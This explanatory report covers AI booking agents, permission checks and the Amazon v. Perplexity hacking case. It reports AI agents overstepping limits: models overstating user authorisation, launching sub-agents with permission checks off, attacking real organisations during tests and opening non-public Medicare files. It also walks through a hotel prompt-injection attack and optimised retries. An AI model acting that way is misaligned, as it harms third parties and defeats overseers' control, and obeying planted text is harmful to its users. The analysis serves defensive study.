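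Some would go further and have a model check actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Anthropic made this check the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and began extending it to most of its Claude apps in late October.

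Those commands were dangerous no matter who requested them, but a purchase is often wrong only for a particular buyer, and models handle these cases much worse. Shimizu and colleagues had 16 models choose between buying, asking and declining, under instructions that ranged from cautious to permissive. The models almost never bought above a stated price ceiling. With non-refundable hotel rates, however, they asked or declined 81% of the time under the most cautious instruction and only 10% under the most permissive. An employee who tells an agent to "just book something" could easily end up with the €338 room.

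A separate checking model can help if it has a narrow question to answer. Shimizu and colleagues used one only to judge whether the product information settled the buyer's stated concern. It stopped every purchase based on weak information and required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if it had always asked. They tested it on prepared cases with the relevant facts neatly labelled, and real booking pages are messier. They could also predict fairly well where an individual would draw the line from 30 to 40 of that person's earlier decisions, but what they learned from someone's fashion purchases did little to predict the same person's decisions about hotel bookings.

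Automatic reviewers also make decisions that users cannot see or adjust, which is Michael and Roesner's main complaint about them. They are language models, so they are vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For the hotel booking, a policy like Progent's can block the €338 rate without prompting anyone. The employee has to decide questions the company has no written rule for, such as whether a hotel forty minutes from the client is acceptable, and is more likely to think about that if it is the only prompt that afternoon.

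## How agents are misled or exceed their task

A valid permission shows that someone agreed to a type of action, but not that every action of that type serves them. If the employee lets the agent book a refundable room for up to €400, the agent can keep to those terms and still book a room the employee would never have picked. Sometimes an outsider causes this deliberately. In other cases, the agent chooses badly or does more than its task requires without any interference.

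### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the employee's request, the company's rules and the words on a hotel's page all as text, and has to infer which of them to follow. An attacker can therefore try to give the agent instructions by writing them in a listing, review or forum comment that the agent will read. This requires no password or access to the company's systems.

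Prompt injections are already on real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes 32,187 test cases built from injections found in pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Automatic filters had selected the pages beforehand, so the number does not show how common injections are on the web as a whole.

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone misleads into using authority they lack. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. A booking agent can also be a confused deputy if the owner of a bad hotel, who cannot charge the company's card, misleads the agent into booking a room with it.

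Checking the agent's credentials does not prevent this kind of attack. The attacker changes what the agent is trying to do without changing its identity, so the token, signature and mandate are all genuine.

### A worse room at €399

Suppose the booking site lists a refundable double at €372, ten minutes from the client's office, and another at €399, forty minutes away. The owner of the second hotel wants agents to choose it. The attack could go like this:

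1. The owner adds text to the hotel's description that looks like an official notice about safety problems at nearby competitors.
2. The agent searches the site, as the employee asked, and reads both listings.
3. The model accepts the notice as true and drops the €372 room.
4. The agent requests the €399 room and gives guest safety as its reason.
5. The site and the wallet run their usual checks, and the company pays.

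| Check | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company's allowlist | An approved site | Pass |
| The policy for this task | Two nights, refundable, at most €400 | Pass |
| The site's check of the access token | Permission to make bookings | Pass |
| The wallet's limit | At most €400 | Pass, with €1 to spare |
| The employee's approval prompt | Nights, price and cancellation terms that match the request | Pass |

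The company loses €27, and the employee spends an extra hour a day travelling. Neither the advance limits nor the request-time checks stop the booking, because none of them compares the room with the ones the agent rejected. An AP2 mandate that listed only rooms the employee had already chosen would block the booking, but the agent would have little to search for.

The approval prompt could help more if ordinary software found the cheapest room that meets the conditions and showed it beside the agent's choice. The employee would see "€372, ten minutes away" next to "€399, forty minutes away". This still depends on the employee reading the prompt, and people often don't.

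Limits set in advance work much better when the attacker needs an action outside the task. If the company had given the agent no e-mail tool, the agent could not follow planted text that told it to e-mail the employee's passport to a stranger. Progent's policies blocked nearly all attacks in tests that used mostly attacks of this kind.

### How often attacks succeed

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the €399 attack. The researchers put attack text worded as a safety warning on a review page, then asked four browser agents in public use for a recommendation, 20 times each. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing every time, Perplexity's Comet 12 times and OpenAI's Codex browser 4 times. A plain planted instruction succeeded 4 times on Edge and never on Comet or Codex. On the fourth agent, Brave's assistant, the two kinds of text worked equally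 well. Twenty trials with one page give only rough rates.

The attacker also needs the agent to find the page. In separate tests where the model read pages returned by a search, the attack succeeded 30% to 57% of the time with a keyword search and 1% to 31% with a search that matched by meaning. The success rate also fell when the model read clean pages alongside the poisoned one.

Attack success rates depend even more on how many times the attacker can try. Chen and colleagues first ran each of 1,024 tasks with the injection as they had found it. When it failed, software examined what the agent had done, rewrote the text and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The last two columns give separate results for attacks that aimed to change the agent's answer and attacks that aimed to change something in its environment, such as a file or a message.

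| Model | Original text | Up to 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
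| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The gap between the last two columns is a problem for permission systems, which restrict actions. Steering the agent to the €399 room only requires changing its answer to "which hotel is best?", and the agent then books that hotel with its ordinary permissions.

Sixty-four attempts with detailed feedback is a lot to allow an attacker. The hotel's owner cannot watch the company's agent work, but if the agent is a commercial product, the owner can buy access to the same product and practice the attack on it.

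Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its own models. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 85% after ten (1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86), so some attacks must have failed consistently. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

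Later Claude models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls that model the company's most robust so far on an external test of this kind.

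In an independent study, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written browser attacks on two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 succeeded, though given the sample size, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. When the same models worked as coding agents, attacks hidden in add-on instructions succeeded up to 100% of the time, which suggests that their makers had trained them mainly against attacks on web pages.

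These results conflict less than they appear to. Saban attributes the high rates in other papers largely to attack text that software has optimised, and Chen and colleagues' table supports this, since text copied from real websites rarely worked until software revised it. A company using a good current model is fairly safe if its agent meets only generic injections, but if the agent regularly books from sellers who could profit from an attack, the company should expect some of them to optimise their text in this way.

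A separate detector can check each page before the agent reads it. When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to do this, the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. An agent that read 20 pages to find a hotel would get about three false alarms. A small detector that the team trained for the job wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4%, depending on the format of the page. (Several of the team work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent.)

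Asking the agent's own model to watch for prompt injections is a weak defence. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked separately.

### Agents that choose badly

An agent can also pick a worse room without reading any planted instruction. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random, 500 times for each of eight types of product. They then fitted a model that gives every product a score *U*, so that the chance of the agent choosing product *j* is:

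P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the saving was small. Sellers can exploit such weaknesses through ordinary marketing. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite a product's description to appeal to agents, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

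Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put agents on both sides of a simulated market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. They scored each purchase as:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the customer would pay to have the need met, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price. *V* is set at twice the average price. If an average stay costs €400, then *V* is €800, and the €372 room scores 800 − 372 = 428. If the employee needs to be near the client, the distant €399 room scores 0 − 399 = −399. A spending limit reflects only the €27 difference in price between the two rooms.

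The agents in this market took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. When the initial search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues also let businesses use fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to a business that planted instructions.

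The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their exact biases have probably changed since. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. Such changes are also a problem, because a company that tests its agent in March may have an agent with different biases in April.

Somewhat newer models still miss changes at checkout. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) describes tests in which a shop raised the price or added items to the basket during the purchase. GPT-5.1 consistently failed to detect the price changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 90% for price changes and 27% for added items, even with a prompt meant to reduce the problem. Shimizu and colleagues later found that models almost never exceed a stated price ceiling. The two findings are compatible, since an agent may obey an explicit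 limit and still overlook an unexplained price rise below it.

The useful check differs from one mistake to the next:

- **A price that rises from €372 to €399 at checkout** stays within the advance limit. A request-time check that fetches the final offer and compares it with the one the agent chose would stop it.
- **Breakfast added to the basket** can fail either kind of check. A mandate for exactly one item would exclude it in advance, and an accurate approval prompt would show it.
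- **Taking the first offer** passes both kinds as companies normally set them up. The company could write a different advance rule, under which its payment software releases money only after the agent has collected three offers. The agent might still prefer the first, but it would at least have something to compare it with.

### Working around a missing permission

Some agents exceed their permissions without outside influence, apparently to finish the job. Anthropic's *System Card* reports that, during use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, always in pursuit of the user's task.

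Deployers' instructions can add to the pressure. In their shopping tests, for example, Shimizu and colleagues told the agent in its prompt that it would not have completed the task if it stopped at a recommendation.

In the hotel example, the agent might tell the booking site that the employee has approved a room when the employee hasn't answered. The spending limit would not prevent this, because the room costs less than €400. A request-time check would prevent it if the site or wallet required an approval signed on the employee's own device.

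### Claude models in real organisations' systems

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four much more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It had also told them, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet.

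The people running the test had given the models permission to attack an invented company. Nobody at the real organisations had permitted anything, and the prompts never listed which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
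| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

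Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its view, and it now says the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead far less often when the text hinted that nobody had authorised the attack.

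Nobody had verified that the test machines were cut off from the internet, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. A written list of permitted systems would probably have helped too, though Mythos 5's behaviour suggests a list in the prompt is weaker than a network block.

Request-time checks could also have worked. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably stop this behaviour, and that the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. However, a check that relies on an agent's own explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

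An agent whose task requires the internet cannot be isolated from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A booking agent also needs internet access, so its deployer has to limit which sites it may reach and what it may do there.

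Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The test models also ran without the safeguards of the released products. In a simulated replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of the newest model's system card on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public software registries.

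### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

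Reading the public files for research needed no special permission. The non-public files did, and only the Australian government could give it.

Two checks evidently failed or were absent. The portal's access control, a request-time check, should have refused the agent the non-public files. On OpenAI's side, an advance rule enforced by software outside the model could have confined the agent to public pages. Either check would have been enough if it had worked. The second matters more to a deployer, because an agent that visits thousands of websites will eventually reach one with weak access control.

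The government also could not respond quickly because OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. In the Anthropic incidents, the two organisations that the company had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

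## Whether a user's permission is enough to enter a website

When OpenAI's agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal, neither it nor its user had any right to them. It is harder to say who is right when the user is allowed to use the site and the site objects only to the agent. Suppose the booking site's terms reserve its accounts for people, and the employee, who has an account there, tells the company's agent to sign in and book a refundable room.

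A shopkeeper can usually refuse to serve an assistant whom a customer sends to the shop. A website's owner often can't tell whether a visitor is a user or the user's AI agent. Anyone who enters a computer system after its owner has refused them may be committing a crime, and the main US case on whether this applies to AI agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

### Amazon's complaint and the injunction

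Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user who has signed in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a product and buy it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop sending agents to its shop. Perplexity agreed, but resumed sending them when it released Comet.

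Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). They also forbid agents to mimic human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs (ConductAtlas, *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*). The Assistant worked inside customers' accounts and did not identify itself. Amazon's complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, says that Comet labelled the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, so that it "covertly poses as a human customer". An honest label would have let Amazon block the agent, which is presumably why Perplexity did not use one.

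Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. For this kind of claim, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorization, or beyond what it was authorised to access,
3. obtained information by doing so,
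4. obtained it from a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing, to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had allowed. The order was due to start on 17 March but never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

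### The Power Ventures precedent

Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social network accounts in one place. Users gave Power access to their Facebook accounts, and Power used that access to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its network address, but Power continued by switching to other addresses.

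The court held that the users' consent was arguably enough at first, but that Power also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had expressly refused. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out despite the friend's consent.

That precedent looks very bad for Perplexity. Its users had consented, as Power's had, and Amazon had told the company to stop both before and after Comet's release. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this framework to AI agents before.

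### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because they thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, which is the first item in the list above. They did not decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how the Assistant works, which mattered a great deal to the result:

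1. The user asks the Assistant to do something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore influence what happens on Amazon without contacting it directly. The judges took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that defines it as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. They read "whoever" to mean a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". On this reading, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves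 amount to entry by Perplexity.

The remark about tools could not have decided the case alone, because Power's software was also a tool and the court still held Power liable. The difference was that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges also noted that the earlier decision had dealt mainly with authorization. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court in that case had assumed without much analysis that Power accessed Facebook's servers.

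A second precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, was closer to Comet. A federal trial court in California found that a browser extension had not accessed Meta's servers when it collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active, since it clicks and buys, but in both cases the software maker's servers had no direct contact with the website.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were entering Amazon's site unlawfully, customers who switched on the Assistant might be helping it do so, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose those customers to prosecution. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one judge had already raised the risk of "unintended consequences" at the hearing in June. Amazon's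 claim under California law failed for much the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

A court also weighs harm and the public interest before it grants an injunction. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges found this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. The judges also found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

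### Amazon's next steps in court

Amazon asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. In its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to decide how "potentially destructive AI agents may enter their secure systems". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

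The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's allegation that what Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit was inconsistent with what its servers did. The allegation could matter a lot because the appeal judges were working from an early record and only predicting who would win. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, the main fact that distinguished Perplexity from Power would no longer hold.

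### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and several legal questions remain. The ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon may still block the Assistant if it can detect it.

**Contract.** According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the data company hiQ that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. But as Ropes & Gray recount, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

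A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but to win a claim against Perplexity based on those terms, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted them too, or that it wrongfully caused customers to break them. The simplest remedy is to act against the customer. In the hotel example, the booking site could close the employee's account for using an agent, even though neither the employee nor the company had hacked anything.

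A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. Ropes & Gray mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property (here, the servers). The judges did not rule out either claim.

**More autonomous agents.** The Assistant relies on a user's instructions. If an agent decided by itself to visit a shop, or if its maker controlled it more closely, a court might treat the maker as the one who gained access. The judges did not say how much autonomy or control would be enough. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns of an invisible line that agent makers may cross without knowing it, leading to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

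**Agents on the maker's servers.** Cooley concludes that agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Many agents run in the cloud so they can keep working after the user closes the laptop.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first US appeals court to consider how federal law applies to AI agents. Other appeals courts could decide differently.

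### Amazon's block of Muse

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud and uses a built-in browser that the user can watch. According to PPC Land, Muse pays with a card number generated for each transaction.

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely. Meta refused, and Amazon blocked the agent, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

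No court has ruled on Muse, so applying the Perplexity decision to it is analysis, not settled law. The relevant facts compare as follows:

| | Power Ventures | Perplexity's Comet | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose computer contacts the site | Power's | The user's | Meta's, through a virtual machine assigned to the user |
| Did the user consent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the site object? | Yes, by letter and a block | Yes, before and after release | Yes, by a request and then a block |
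| Result under the CFAA | Power was liable | Amazon is unlikely to prove access | No ruling |

Muse's requests take a route more like Power's than Comet's. If Meta tried to get around the block and Amazon sued, Amazon could argue that Meta's own machine had entered Amazon's system. If a court agreed, it would reach the question that the Perplexity judges avoided, and *Power Ventures* would favour Amazon because Meta's users cannot override an express refusal. Amazon would still have to prove the other items in the list, but the $5,000 loss would probably not be difficult to prove, because the court in *Power Ventures* counted the hours Facebook's staff spent investigating and responding.

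Meta would have a serious reply, because the legal question is which person gained access, and the user still chose the shop and told Muse what to buy. A virtual machine reserved for one user is arguably that user's computer, even if it stands in Meta's building. Goldman mentions the Cablevision case, in which a court held that customers using the company's video recorder service made the recordings because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, so it would not bind a court here, but the reasoning carries over quite naturally. The rule of lenity would also help Meta, since Muse's users would face the same risk of prosecution as Comet's.

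On balance, Amazon would have a much stronger hacking claim against Meta than against Perplexity, though it could still lose. An injunction would be harder to get than a finding that Meta accessed its site, because the Perplexity judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon would need better evidence that Muse causes harm.

For now, Amazon can block the agents it recognises without going to court. A site can recognise a cloud agent fairly easily if its traffic comes from its maker's network addresses, but an agent that runs in a customer's own browser and doesn't identify itself looks much like the customer. Running an agent on the user's machine is also safer for its maker under the CFAA, so companies that want to avoid both lawsuits and blocks have a bad incentive to move their agents there and not identify them.

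In the hotel booking, the company's agent resembles Comet if it works inside the browser on the employee's laptop, and Muse if it runs on the agent maker's servers. If it runs on the company's own server, the company itself may be gaining access, and continuing after the booking site has told it to stop would be unwise.

### The case for letting sites refuse

The booking site's best argument is about security. Planted text could mislead an agent signed in to the employee's account, and the site cannot inspect or correct the agent. The employee may accept that risk, but the site shares it because it has to deal with disputed bookings and angry customers.

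Agents also make fraud harder to detect. Sites look for stolen accounts partly by noticing when a customer's typing, mouse movements or device suddenly change. A legitimate agent changes all of these at once. If many customers use unlabelled agents, sites must either keep asking them to prove who they are or relax the checks that catch thieves.

Advertising income is another reason, though sites mention it less readily. Perplexity told the court that Amazon was protecting its advertising and its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Wanting to protect that income is not in itself improper. Sellers pay for prominent places in search results because people look at them, and that money helps pay for the shop. If an agent skips the advertisements, the shop still pays to serve the page, while the agent's maker gains influence over what the customer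 buys and could sell that influence. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as one over who owns the customer relationship and how money will change hands.

Finally, the site's owner pays for the servers and can normally choose whom to do business with. The small hotel with the €370 room may not want to deal with software that holds rooms and then releases them, and it shouldn't have to prove a security threat before refusing. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is the easiest part of the owner's case to accept, since no site can set fair rules for agents it can't recognise. But Amazon's terms also keep identified agents out of customers' accounts, which makes the demand less persuasive.

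### The case for letting users choose an agent

The employee is entitled to sign in, see the prices and book. If the agent does only what the employee could do by hand, the site loses nothing it was entitled to keep. On this view, a person may choose software to read and click for them much as they may choose a browser, and the site has no more right to insist that a human read its pages than to insist that customers read its advertisements.

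Some disabled people may need an agent to use a website. A blind customer may struggle with a badly labelled booking form, and someone with limited hand movement may be unable to use a small date picker. An agent that takes spoken instructions can make such a site usable. A ban on all agents in customers' accounts also excludes these people, and a rule against passing CAPTCHAs could stop an agent where its user most needs help.

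Letting websites exclude agents could also harm competition. If a dominant shop can admit its own agent and exclude all others, customers lose a source of independent advice. This argument against exclusion is much weaker when the website belongs to a small hotel.

ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a different argument for Perplexity. Its main concern is journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study large platforms. In one project, for example, volunteers used a special browser to share what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The tools resemble Comet because they act inside an account with its owner's consent. The brief gives three reasons why Amazon's reading of the CFAA would endanger such work:

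- **Consent.** A platform could stop users from sharing information that they are allowed to see.
- **Public information.** Collecting a page that anyone can read might become illegal merely because the user had signed in.
- **Letters.** A platform could create criminal liability by sending a letter, including to a researcher looking for evidence against it.

The brief supports its concern with a survey of 167 researchers, who reported that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. More than half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, also supports Perplexity.

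The brief's strongest argument is the one about letters, because a private company should not be able to decide who commits a federal crime. To support its argument about consent, the brief cites *Power Ventures* for the idea that a service with the user's consent "stands in the user's shoes", but the court in that case accepted consent only until Facebook objected. Most of the brief's examples also involve reading information, which a site has less reason to restrict than making bookings.

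These arguments support limits on hacking law more clearly than they support a right to use an agent. Such a right would force sites to serve agents, which is a much bigger step than protecting an agent's maker from prosecution. A sensible version would probably apply only to dominant sites and to agents that identify themselves, and it would let a site refuse an agent for security reasons but not merely because the agent ignores advertisements.

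Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that the two companies were in talks, with advertising and search as key issues. This suggests that money matters a great deal in the dispute, but it doesn't show that Amazon's security concerns are a pretext. Muse already supports the Personal Agent Protocol, so the companies could make a deal without first finding a way to identify the agent. A small agent maker has less to offer Amazon than Meta does and may not get the same terms.

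### Rules outside the United States

Other countries define illegal access differently, so the route a request takes may matter less there. Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Sending instructions to an agent on somebody else's laptop could fit those words more easily than it fits the Ninth Circuit's concept of entry. The prosecution would still have to show that the access was unauthorised, which again raises the question of whether the user's permission is enough when the site has refused access.

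The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish serious cases of intentional access "without right" that infringe a security measure. Using an agent to bypass a block therefore carries more legal risk than using one that ignores a restriction in the terms of service. Such a restriction can still be enforceable under contract law. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a website that compared air fares, the EU's highest court held that EU database law does not stop a site from restricting by contract the use of a database that the law does not protect.

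The EU has given users a stronger position in banking. Its second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, lets customers use outside companies to view their online payment accounts or start payments from them. The bank cannot require a contract with the outside company, and it may refuse access only for justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use. The customer's consent is enough because regulators have already checked the company, which needs a licence or registration and has to identify itself to the bank.

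No such rule covers shops or hotels in general. The closest is in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to a few very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace and Booking.com. Users of those platforms can authorise a third party to receive their data continuously and free of charge. An employee could use this rule to give an agent their booking history, but it does not require Booking.com to accept a new booking from that agent.

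## Who answers for an agent's purchases and actions

A booking site may allow the company's agent to use it and still face a dispute over what the agent bought. Suppose the agent books the €338 non-refundable room, the client cancels the meeting and the hotel keeps the money. The company then has to determine who caused the mistake, what anyone can prove about the employee's instructions, and who bears the loss.

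Who caused an agent's mistake, what the signed evidence shows, and who bears the loss are separate questions that can have different answers. For example, a hotel's owner may have caused a booking mistake by planting text that steered a company's agent to a cheaper rate. The only signed evidence may be a mandate that limits the price but doesn't mention refunds. The company may still have to bear the loss because it chose to use an agent.

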